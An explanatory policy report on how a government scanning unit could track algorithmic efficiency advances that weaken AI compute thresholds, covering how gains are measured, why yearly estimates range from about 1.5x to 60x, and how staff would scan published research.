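# Tracking AI efficiency advances through published research and private talks with developers

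## What efficiency advances are and why governments would watch for them

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. In training, a developer uses an enormous body of data to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. An efficiency advance is a change in method that achieves the same capability with less compute. After several such advances, a capability that once required compute above the threshold can be achieved with compute below it. Governments could respond by setting up a scanning unit, a permanent technical staff who read published research, talk with developers in confidence and report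 efficiency advances to the officials responsible for the rules.

### Compute as a yardstick for rules

Training compute is the total number of FLOP, or floating-point operations, in a training run. Each FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and so can work out a customer's total FLOP without looking at their code or data. A cluster of 10,000 hypothetical chips, each sustaining 4 x 10^14 operations a second, would perform about 3.5 x 10^23 FLOP in a day and need some 290 days to reach 10^26.

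Officials care about what a model can do, and they use training compute, measured in FLOP, as a proxy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that a rule tied to capabilities would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two further advantages of compute: there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, and data centre operators may be able to verify the figure. The report also lists drawbacks, including that rapid gains in algorithmic efficiency may force very frequent updates to the thresholds. It concludes that if governments use compute thresholds at all, they may do best to treat them as an inexpensive first filter for identifying developers who deserve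 a closer look.

### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper for two reasons. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes hardware price performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, from algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given number of operations. In the paper's notation, an investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), which yields performance p = f_a(b). Both functions improve over time. The price performance of machine-learning chips doubled roughly every two years, and the compute needed to classify images to a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

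Their example of the combined effect is an image classifier that reaches 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The two trends account for most of the drop, since over four years they imply chips about four times better and algorithms about forty times better, which together would cut $1,000 to roughly $6.

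Cheaper chips and better algorithms both let a developer do more with a fixed budget, but they have opposite effects on the reach of a rule that counts FLOP. Cheaper chips leave the number of operations unchanged, so more developers can afford to cross the threshold and come under the rule. A better algorithm cuts the number of operations, so a run below the threshold can produce the same capability. Staff who track efficiency advances therefore have to exclude hardware gains from their figures. If a developer announces that training costs have fallen tenfold, officials can conclude little about the threshold until someone has worked out how much of the fall came from chips. Some gains depend on both hardware and algorithms. For example, chips that calculate with shorter, less precise numbers have raised price performance by up to a factor of ten, but developers benefit only where their training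 methods tolerate the lower precision.

The compute-equivalent gain of an efficiency advance is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Algorithmic progress is the combined rate at which efficiency advances cut the compute needed to reach a fixed capability.

Developers can also raise a model's capability in ways that barely show up in its training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several. A model can do more computation when it answers a question. A developer can train an existing model further for a purpose (fine-tuning), typically with less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Definitions matter here because a distilled model looks remarkably efficient if staff count only its own training run, and much less so if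 they add the compute used for the stronger model.

### How a fixed threshold weakens

If a capability takes C FLOP today and efficiency advances divide that requirement by r every year, it will take C / r^t FLOP after t years. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP and applies two illustrative rates.

| Years elapsed | FLOP needed if the requirement falls 3x a year | FLOP needed if the requirement falls 16x a year |
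|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 x 10^25 | 6.3 x 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 x 10^25 | 3.9 x 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 x 10^24 | 2.4 x 10^22 |

After two years, the run that first took 290 days on the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 32 days at the lower rate and a little over one day at the higher rate. If officials reviewed a threshold every two years, they would find it out of date by a factor of 9 at the lower rate and 256 at the higher. How often they need to review it depends almost entirely on which rate is closer to the truth, and published estimates cover an even wider range. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3x to 60x a year.

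Efficiency advances come quickly partly because developers can put a better training algorithm straight into their next training run, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains. Much of the research is also ordinary engineering and intellectual work that AI systems may take over relatively early, which could speed up progress further.

The table is a simplification because it applies one constant rate of cost decline to every capability and every size of training run. Some efficiency advances are scale-dependent, meaning that their gain changes with the size of the run, so a figure from small experiments may mislead officials about large ones.

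The claim that a fixed threshold catches less over time is also somewhat ambiguous. Egan and Heim, writing when the compute in training runs was doubling every six to twelve months, expected a growing number of developers to cross a fixed threshold. That can happen even as models below the threshold become more capable. If the threshold is meant to single out the few largest runs of the day, growth in training runs makes it too broad, and officials might want to raise it. If it is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, algorithmic progress makes it too narrow, and they would want to lower it. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accordingly allows for moving the threshold in either direction, based on algorithmic efficiency, better knowledge of which models are risky, and changes in society's ability to cope with them. The US executive order then in force and the EU AI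 Act both anticipated updates.

Lowering the compute threshold works only for so long. *The Closing Window* describes how, as requirements fall, developers can train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. It predicts that rules relying on compute will become infeasible if one consumer graphics card is enough. A scanning unit could tell officials how fast that point was approaching, but could not delay it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and test new algorithms, so restrictions on compute may partly offset the problem by slowing algorithmic progress.

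### Who reaches a capability first

Falling requirements help developers in different ways. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects, adapting a model that Tucker and colleagues built in 2020 for gains in data efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys higher performance each year, for every investor, including the largest. Pilz and colleagues illustrate these effects with actors of different budgets who at first cannot train a model with a certain "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the best-funded actor reaches it first, and by the time the others follow, the leader has developed something new.

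For a government, this means that a dangerous capability will probably appear first at one of a handful of frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. It then spreads to others. Pilz and colleagues stress the importance of the interval in between, when governments and developers can test for harm and build defences. They recommend that governments use this time by setting up information-sharing arrangements with the largest compute investors. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the interval. If budgets and chip prices stay as they are, a developer that can afford a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present capability after about 25 months at the 3x rate and about 10 months at the 16x rate.

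The simple version of the model assumes that everyone has equal access to efficiency improvements, but Pilz and colleagues themselves relax that assumption. Large investors employ many talented researchers and may keep their findings private. An advance that a leading developer uses but doesn't publish widens its advantage, and outsiders who rely only on published papers will underestimate what that developer can do with a given amount of compute. Openness reduces the advantage, because when a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, others get the capability without paying for the original training. The date of such a release can't be predicted from estimates of algorithmic progress.

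Pilz and colleagues use "performance" for hard measures, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word, and "capability" for what the model can do in the world, such as solving a coding problem. Capabilities may emerge abruptly even while performance improves continuously. Staff could therefore follow a smooth curve of falling compute and still be surprised by what a model on that curve can do.

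### From horizon scanning to the monitoring of AI

Governments already do something similar in other fields through horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of developments that may call for a decision. Health is the best-documented case. In September 1997, a European workshop of 27 policy makers and researchers from 12 countries applied the term to the detection and early evaluation of new health care technologies. In 2010, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality established the first publicly funded health care scanning programme in the United States. Biosecurity specialists also scan for emerging biological threats.

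The established health programmes tend to work in the same order. Staff settle who will use the findings and how much time they have. They search, discard irrelevant results, rank the rest by the users' needs and assess the likely effect of the highest-ranked items. Reviewers check the product before it goes out, and staff revise it on a schedule or when something significant happens. Most of this would carry over to efficiency advances, except the lead time, because a new treatment usually goes through trials before doctors adopt it, while a developer needs nobody's approval to change a training method.

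In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, of the AI developer Anthropic, made an early case for doing something similar with AI. They argued that governments lacked timely and detailed information about the technology, and that convening experts when a question arose was too ad hoc and too slow. They drew a comparison with inflation, which governments measure continuously because they could not manage an economy without the figures. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time to show changes. One measurement they proposed resembles the work of a scanning unit, with staff reading research papers to assess how much computation had gone into a given AI capability. They thought that measuring inputs such as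 computation might sometimes give earlier warning than test scores or the observation of products already on sale.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the core of this work in-house, to build skills in the public service and avoid dependence on outside suppliers. They warned that the work would most naturally fail if the measurement body had no connection to the right parts of government and produced information no one could use in a decision. To avoid this, they proposed small pilot projects, each answering a question for a known official. Under their proposal, governments would see only what an ordinary customer could see and would not seek privileged access to companies' intellectual property, although they allowed that monitoring for national security might involve confidential exchanges between industry and government about emerging threats.

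That restriction was easier to accept while developers published freely. Two years later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method for competitive and safety reasons. The institute, a British research body, surveyed existing efforts to track AI and found weaknesses in each. Epoch, a non-profit research group, kept a database of more than 500 models, but it depended on what developers published and missed unreleased models. Stanford University's AI Index came out once a year and could quickly become outdated.

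The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that a government could fill gaps that private trackers cannot, because it can act as a trusted intermediary for commercially sensitive information and can compel disclosure by law if necessary. It suggested that the UK Government ask frontier developers to give notice when they begin large training runs. Horizon scanning was among the approaches it reviewed. It mentioned compute efficiency only briefly, as one of several measures that would give a fuller picture of progress than test scores do.

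In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of compute, much as banks must verify their clients, and to report high-risk cases to the US government. The requirement would start at a threshold in FLOP, which they suggested setting at about the level used for the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. They wanted the threshold to be "dynamic", with the government reassessing it regularly in close consultation with industry, lowering it if algorithms became more efficient and perhaps raising it if society became better at managing the risks. A new unit in the US Department of Commerce would design, administer, update and enforce the scheme, and a working group of experts from companies, government and universities could advise on revisions. Egan and Heim acknowledged that consulting industry is risky because companies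 know far more than a young regulator does, and that the unit would need outside expertise to avoid capture by the firms it oversees.

Their unit would run a customer-identification scheme, and they did not describe staff whose main task is finding efficiency advances. The idea of a scanning unit draws on their proposal and three later documents, none of which describes it in full. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out options for giving governments visibility, including compulsory reporting of training compute and the use of public information about compute to estimate developers' capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have an international body monitor medium-sized training runs, partly to keep somewhat up to date with algorithmic progress that continued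 despite the treaty's bans. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes the yearly reduction in compute needed for a fixed level of performance as a metric, and cautions that accurate figures could require developers to train extra models they would never use.

Such a unit would start by searching papers, technical reports and released models for methods that reduce the compute a capability needs. Because frontier developers do not publish everything, some staff would also have to talk with them privately, under terms that let a company disclose a method without handing it to competitors. A developer may have reasons to overstate an advance or keep quiet about one, so staff would have to check what it tells the government against other evidence. The unit would then report to officials in a form they can use, estimating how far a threshold has slipped and stating how sure staff are of the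 figure. Staffing would limit all of this work, because the people able to judge a new training method are largely the people developers want to hire, and each additional developer means more conversations to hold and answers to check.

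## How the size of an efficiency advance is measured

To report how much efficiency advances have weakened a compute threshold, staff must measure the size of each advance. The standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs to match it. If the old method takes 6 x 10^24 FLOP and the new one takes 2 x 10^24, the gain is 3x. Researchers often measure performance by a language model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next word of a text.

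*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies frequently find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and once in a while 10x. Small gains still matter if they compound, since ten independent gains of 1.2x would multiply to 1.2^10, or about 6x.

### Several gains together

The gains from two methods multiply when each method saves the same proportion of compute whether or not the developer also uses the other. A method with a gain of 2x cuts a training run from 12 x 10^24 FLOP to 6 x 10^24, and a second with a gain of 3x cuts that to 2 x 10^24, for a combined gain of 6x. The combined gain is smaller than the product when both methods remove the same waste. For example, if both work mainly by keeping training stable, the one the developer adopts first leaves little for the other to fix.

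Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this on small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced modern components with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Multiplying the separate results for four components gave a predicted gain of 3.55x. When they replaced all four at once, the gain was only 1.33x. They found the same pattern when they compared the modern transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that transformers displaced after 2017. The separate results predicted a gain of 21.7x, and the measured gain was 7.9x. In their view, an old part may fit badly into a modern design, so swapping it in alone makes it look worse than it was. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the measured gains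 of 1.33x and 7.9x come from fitted curves, while individual training runs gave 2.7x and 5.9x.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Patel and Han trained small models on the combinations of seven published sets of model-building methods and seven collections of training text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better methods gave a 3.7x gain and six years of better text gave 12x, which would multiply to 44x. But they report a joint rate of 1.57x a year, which compounds to only about 15x over six years. They still describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding one effect for the method and one for the text explained 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. But effects that add in test scores need not multiply in compute. Staff who multiplied together every gain they read about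 would probably overstate how far a threshold had slipped.

### Gains that change with the size of the run

A single number is enough only if the gain is the same for small and large runs. To see when it is, take the part of the loss that training can remove, leaving out the floor that exists because text is partly unpredictable. This part tends to fall as a power of compute. Write it as A·C^(-a) for the old method and B·C^(-b) for the new one, where C is the compute in the run. The old method matches the new one when it uses an amount of compute C_old that satisfies

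A · C_old^(-a) = B · C^(-b)

Solving for C_old gives

C_old = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a)

and dividing by C gives the gain:

gain = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a - 1)

If a and b are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is constant. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute. With the invented values a = 0.050 and b = 0.055, b/a - 1 is 0.1, so the gain rises by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26, for each tenfold increase in compute. Between 10^20 and 10^26 FLOP, it rises by a factor of 10^0.6, or about fourfold. The table shows the gain when A and B are set to make it 2x at 10^20 FLOP.

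| Compute used by the new method (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 0.8x |
| 10^18 | 1.3x |
| 10^20 | 2.0x |
| 10^22 | 3.2x |
| 10^24 | 5.0x |
| 10^26 | 8.0x |

Below about 10^17 FLOP, this new method does worse than the old one, and a laboratory that tested it only in that range would discard it. Staff also have to specify whether they are expressing the gain as a function of the old method's compute or the new method's. Gundlach and colleagues use the old method's compute, and on that basis the gain from the same hypothetical advance grows by a factor of about 3.5 over the same six orders of magnitude.

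Josephson gives two real examples. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing through a network within a steady range, sped up the small networks of 2016, and developers still use it in large models. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a transformer needs to relate the words of a text to one another. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its benefits were not obvious. The method became important as models grew and memory became scarce, and developers used it in large models such as PaLM and Falcon.

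The contrast is helpful, but Josephson's team did not measure how either gain changed with scale. They ran their experiments on a model of about 165 million parameters and inferred the rest from published work. They report a training gain of 1x, or no gain, for multi-query attention, because its advantage is in memory, which a FLOP count leaves out. Their combined gain of 3.5x for layer normalisation and two other methods has a related problem. One of those two, FlashAttention, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, as Gundlach and colleagues note. If a rule counts FLOP, staff need to know how much of a quoted gain is a saving in FLOP.

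For the change from LSTMs to transformers, Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves across a range of model sizes, though all of their models had fewer than 30 million parameters. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, which implies that the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute. The advantage was 7.9x at a fairly high loss and 29x at a lower loss, which takes a longer run to reach. They extended the curves to the larger runs of 2017 and got about 77x. For 2023, when a notable model typically used about 1.3 x 10^22 FLOP, they put the total gain from all the advances they considered at 3,360x. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20x.

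These extrapolations are fragile. If the gap between the two exponents is wrong by 25 per cent, the 2023 total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even when the curves are made to match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece by the researcher Anson Ho, similarly criticises an earlier version of the work for using runs below 10^18 FLOP to infer gains at 10^23. Ho still thinks the results support scale dependence, partly because researchers have known for some time that some designs scale better than others.

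The gains from other advances also seem to change with scale, though not all in the same direction. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites one paper that puts the gain at 7x at 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20x at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both papers the gain increases with compute. Forethought also cites work suggesting that filtering training text helps less as runs grow, until it is best not to filter at all.

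Scale dependence makes the choice of old method much more important. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that invents nothing new but trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency appears to rise by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer, over which they assume a constant 2x advantage.

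### Estimates of the yearly rate

Researchers usually measure the combined rate of algorithmic progress by comparing many models released over several years. The most familiar result, about 3x a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared the loss, or prediction error, of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They started with a formula in which loss falls as parameters and training data increase, then added terms that let each parameter and piece of data become more useful every year. The fitted formula implied that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7x a year, with a range of about 1.8x to 6x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 source.

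This estimate is best treated as historical, since its data stop in 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho himself now calls that assumption clearly false, and cites a critique according to which the true rate may be as little as a ninth of the published one.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) replaced text prediction with a broader capability scale, which combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They wrote capability as k·log(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is the benefit from more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k within three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in one generation share a training recipe, and the average was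 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is very sensitive to k. It is 4x a year with the value from the second LLaMA generation alone and 20x with the value from LLaMA 3.1.

Aaron Scher's post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), gives a much higher figure. For each of several capability levels, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell by 16x a year on the median line, and by about 60x in a weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement. A commenter on the full post objected that two models notorious for inefficient training, Llama 3.1-405B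 and Grok 3, accounted for the result. Scher removed both and got a median of 16x and a weighted average of 44x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the tests, but agreed that 3x was too low for this kind of progress.

Three sources from 2026 add to the range of estimates. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated progress shared by all developers from the lasting advantages of particular companies and the peculiarities of single models. Shared progress was 7.5x from the first period of their data to the last, or roughly 3.5x a year. Patel and Han's joint rate of 1.57x is the lowest of the group, but it comes from controlled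 experiments. Ho's own guess, in the Epoch AI piece, is 10x a year including post-training, the later stages that adapt a model to its tasks.

| Estimate | Reduction in compute needed, per year | Uncertainty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 3x | 1.5x to 64x after Epoch AI updated the data | Text-prediction error, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 6x | 1x to 50x | Combined benchmark scores |
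| Scher (2025) | 16x to 60x; his overall expectation is 20x | 2x to 200x (80 per cent interval) | Least compute at each capability level, 2023 to 2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | 2.1x | about 1.8x to 2.6x if the exponent gap changes by 25 per cent | Small experiments extrapolated along the growth in compute, 2012 to 2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues (2026) | roughly 3.5x | Not stated as a yearly range | Scores on one benchmark, shared progress only |
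| Patel and Han (2026) | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x (one standard deviation) | Experiments up to 10^19 FLOP |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | 10x | 2x to 50x (80 per cent interval) | Judgement from published estimates |

The narrow range for Patel and Han reflects only the noise in their own experiments and doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the rate holds for frontier models.

### Why the estimates disagree

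Much of the gap comes from measuring two different kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is how much the most capable models gain from better methods at a given amount of compute. Scher measured catch-up progress and suggests it may be faster because followers can train on the first model's outputs, know the goal is achievable, and may learn how the leader did it. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires knowing what an old method would have achieved with far more compute than anyone used with it.

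Mertens and colleagues found very different rates of progress within one set of data. Shared progress was 7.5x over the period. The smallest run that reached a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, shrank by a factor of 50 among major developers and by nearly 8,000 when smaller developers were included. These larger figures are based on the single model that reached the score with the least compute at each date, so they include company secrets and specialised training as well as shared progress. At the frontier, greater compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Officials need a catch-up rate to estimate when a small developer could reach today's leading capability, and a frontier rate to estimate what the leaders can do with next year's compute.

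The measured size of an advance also depends on the capability chosen. Mertens and colleagues found shared progress of 11x on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 7.5x on MMLU-Pro. Scher's lines for different capability levels ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year, and the 2x came from models released only five weeks apart. Such extremes are due more to a shortage of models with known compute than to the technology.

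Estimates also differ with the scale of the training runs. Researchers usually treat algorithmic progress as whatever improvement the growth in compute does not explain, much as economists estimate productivity growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual model is wrong because most advances have favoured large runs. In that case, some of the apparent invention comes from old methods working better at greater scale. Forethought, using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, calculates that the compute requirement halved about every 7 months when compute grew as it actually did, but only about every 13 months for runs held at 10^18 FLOP. This is probably one reason Patel and Han's small experiments gave such a low rate. They suggest this themselves, and add that they left out several kinds of advance and tested on fairly easy questions.

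Post-training accounts for some of the remaining difference. The 2024 estimate and the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues exclude it, while the estimates by Ho, Denain and colleagues and by Scher include some of it. Ho thinks even these two mostly reflect pre-training, because developers publish little about the compute they spend on later stages. The omission is serious for recent models, because much of their improvement has come from post-training.

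Estimates that agree may also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One is the 2024 figure for pre-training, one is a guess by Amodei, and one uses the falling price of running open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the match between training-based and price-based figures as real agreement and combines them in a baseline. Combining them is reasonable for a broad model of AI progress, but the result is weaker support for moving a threshold on training compute, because a method can make a model cheaper to run without reducing the FLOP needed to train it.

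No single rate fits every rule, and the range of 3x to 60x a year in *The Closing Window* mixes these different quantities. The evidence favours a rate well above 3x for catch-up at recent capability levels, and a lower rate for runs held at a small size. Ho's range of 2x to 50x is wide enough to be believable, but officials using it would face a 25-fold gap between the low and high estimates after only one year.

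### What a training-efficiency figure mixes in

Better data may be the largest hidden component of measured efficiency gains. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data, though he allows that new methods have recently begun to contribute more. Ho finds the argument plausible because model designs have changed too little to account for the estimated gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10x a year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient. Patel and Han also found a larger gain from text (12x) than from model-building methods (3.7x), though they warn that careful data selection may help small models more than large ones. A threshold becomes outdated whether the gain comes from data or a better algorithm, but staff should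 still record the two separately, because a gain from text may depend on material that other developers can't obtain.

Distillation can make a developer that relies on an existing model appear to have made an efficiency advance of its own. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 per cent of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3 per cent of its training compute. That looks like a gain of more than 30x until staff add the compute for BERT, which served as the teacher. Which figure officials need depends on who can use the teacher. If anyone can download it, a new developer can reach the capability with the smaller amount of compute, but if only the original company can use it, the developer must first train its own teacher. Training on text generated by a larger model raises the same problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out for this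 reason, while Scher's catch-up figure reflects them.

Ho's review cites gains from individual post-training methods, such as fine-tuning, that are usually between 5x and 30x. These figures are rough and depend heavily on the task. A method that helps with mathematics may do nothing for biology, so a unit can't assume the method's gain applies to every capability a rule covers.

Extra compute at use complicates the comparison further. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained roughly as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but they also cost considerably more per answer. If staff record only the training run, they will count as an efficiency advance what is partly a shift of compute from training to use. The commenter on Scher's post raised this objection, arguing that training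 compute was a good measure of total cost until reasoning models arrived. Scher replied that today's tasks take so little compute in absolute terms that, if they were dangerous, the cost per answer would hardly matter. He may well be right for a rule about catastrophic misuse, but cost per answer matters for a rule about widespread commercial use because it would limit how many people could use the capability.

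Developers can also shift compute the other way, from use to training. They often train a small model on far more data than would be optimal for training alone, because a small model is cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a tenfold reduction in compute at use takes ten to a hundred times more training compute. Such a model looks inefficient in a comparison of training runs even if its developer has excellent methods. Patel and Han estimate that some frontier models are trained on up to 100 times the data that would be optimal for training alone. A unit that took these models' training compute at face value would overestimate how much someone would need to reach the same capability if running costs didn't matter.

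Prices are even harder to interpret. The price of a fixed capability has fallen by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explains that this decline partly reflects better hardware, companies' pricing decisions, distillation and the extra training that makes small models more capable. A sudden price cut could give staff a reason to look more closely at a developer, but they could not convert it into a compute-equivalent gain.

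### What to record for each advance

A scanning unit should keep the components of each gain separate, so it can recalculate the figure when officials ask about a different threshold or capability. At a minimum, staff would record the following:

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| The old method, its date and how well researchers tuned it | A weak or outdated comparison inflates the gain |
| The test of performance and the level reached | Gains differ between text prediction, mathematics and other tasks |
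| FLOP used by each method at three or more sizes of run, including the largest tested | Two sizes give a slope, and a third shows whether the slope holds |
| The gain at each size, with a range | A single average hides scale dependence |
| The gain on top of methods already in use | Separate gains may overlap |
| The training data behind each result | Better text can look like a better algorithm |
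| Compute for teacher models and generated text | Distillation moves cost to an earlier run |
| Compute for fine-tuning and other post-training | Figures for pre-training leave it out |
| Compute per answer at the tested level | A developer may have moved cost from training to use |
| Savings in memory, time and money, each on its own line | These do not reduce the FLOP that a rule counts |

Tuning is on the list because a new method can look much better than an old one if the old one was poorly tuned. For example, researchers long thought that SGD, a simple procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, was much worse for transformers than the newer Adam. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gap of 1.67x, but they cite later work that found a very small gap with better settings for SGD.

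Staff will rarely be able to fill in every line. Published experiments are often too small to show the slope, although staff could repeat some of them at a few modest sizes. Outsiders can often only infer a developer's methods from the models it releases. Where a figure is missing, staff should note that in the record and give the gain only for tested conditions. The entry for the invented advance above might read "2x at 10^20 FLOP on text prediction, rising about 1.26 times per tenfold increase in compute, untested above 10^21".

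## How staff would scan published research

To find efficiency advances, staff would gather new papers, model reports, code, patents and contest results, and discard most of them. From the rest, they would extract the claimed gain, the old method used for comparison and the size of the training run. They would then repeat the most promising experiments at two or more sizes, watch for developers adopting the new methods, and record how confident they are. Researchers have already tried most of these steps for other purposes, and their results show which parts are hard.

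### Gathering material

Papers are the largest source, and their number is rising. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, counted papers on a large preprint server and found the fastest growth in the AI category. Titles and abstracts in that category have also become more alike since November 2022. Peer review may be a less reliable guide than it was. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Study of 7.2 million papers*, describes a preprint in which AI's share of computer science papers rose from about 40 per cent to more than 55 per cent between 2017 and 2025, while reviewers' average confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale of 0 to 5.

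Some developers publish a technical document, called a model report, with a new model. These reports are fewer than research papers but more useful, because they list methods that a developer has used in a large training run. Patent applications generally become public 18 months after filing. At a rate of 3x a year, the compute needed for a capability falls about fivefold in that time, so patents can confirm what a company was working on but give little early warning.

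Some advances appear in code first. Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. The records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for 6.7x, adapted methods for 3.0x and newly invented ones for 1.6x. For a scanning unit, the contest is therefore mainly a free test of published ideas, and the code shows exactly what each entrant changed. The contest leaves out failed ideas, although the contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on them, according to The Decoder's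 *METR introduces a new metric*.

Staff could easily overestimate the contest's pace, because a 31x speedup in 22 months works out to about 6.5x a year. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the experiments on small transformers and LSTMs, Gundlach instead counts progress from GPT-2's release in 2019 and gets about 1.6x a year. The lower figure is more reasonable, since according to METR the early records mostly caught up with existing research. Gundlach also estimates that nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer FLOP. The gains were only slightly smaller when contestants' methods were used to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters instead of 124 million, but the contest's founder expects some of the tricks not to work at larger sizes.

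Staff also have to decide whose work to read. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers the best evidence on who can originate an advance. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they built on. For each innovation, he read the original paper, added up the compute used to train every model in it, and noted the speed of the hardware. He got some missing values from the researchers.

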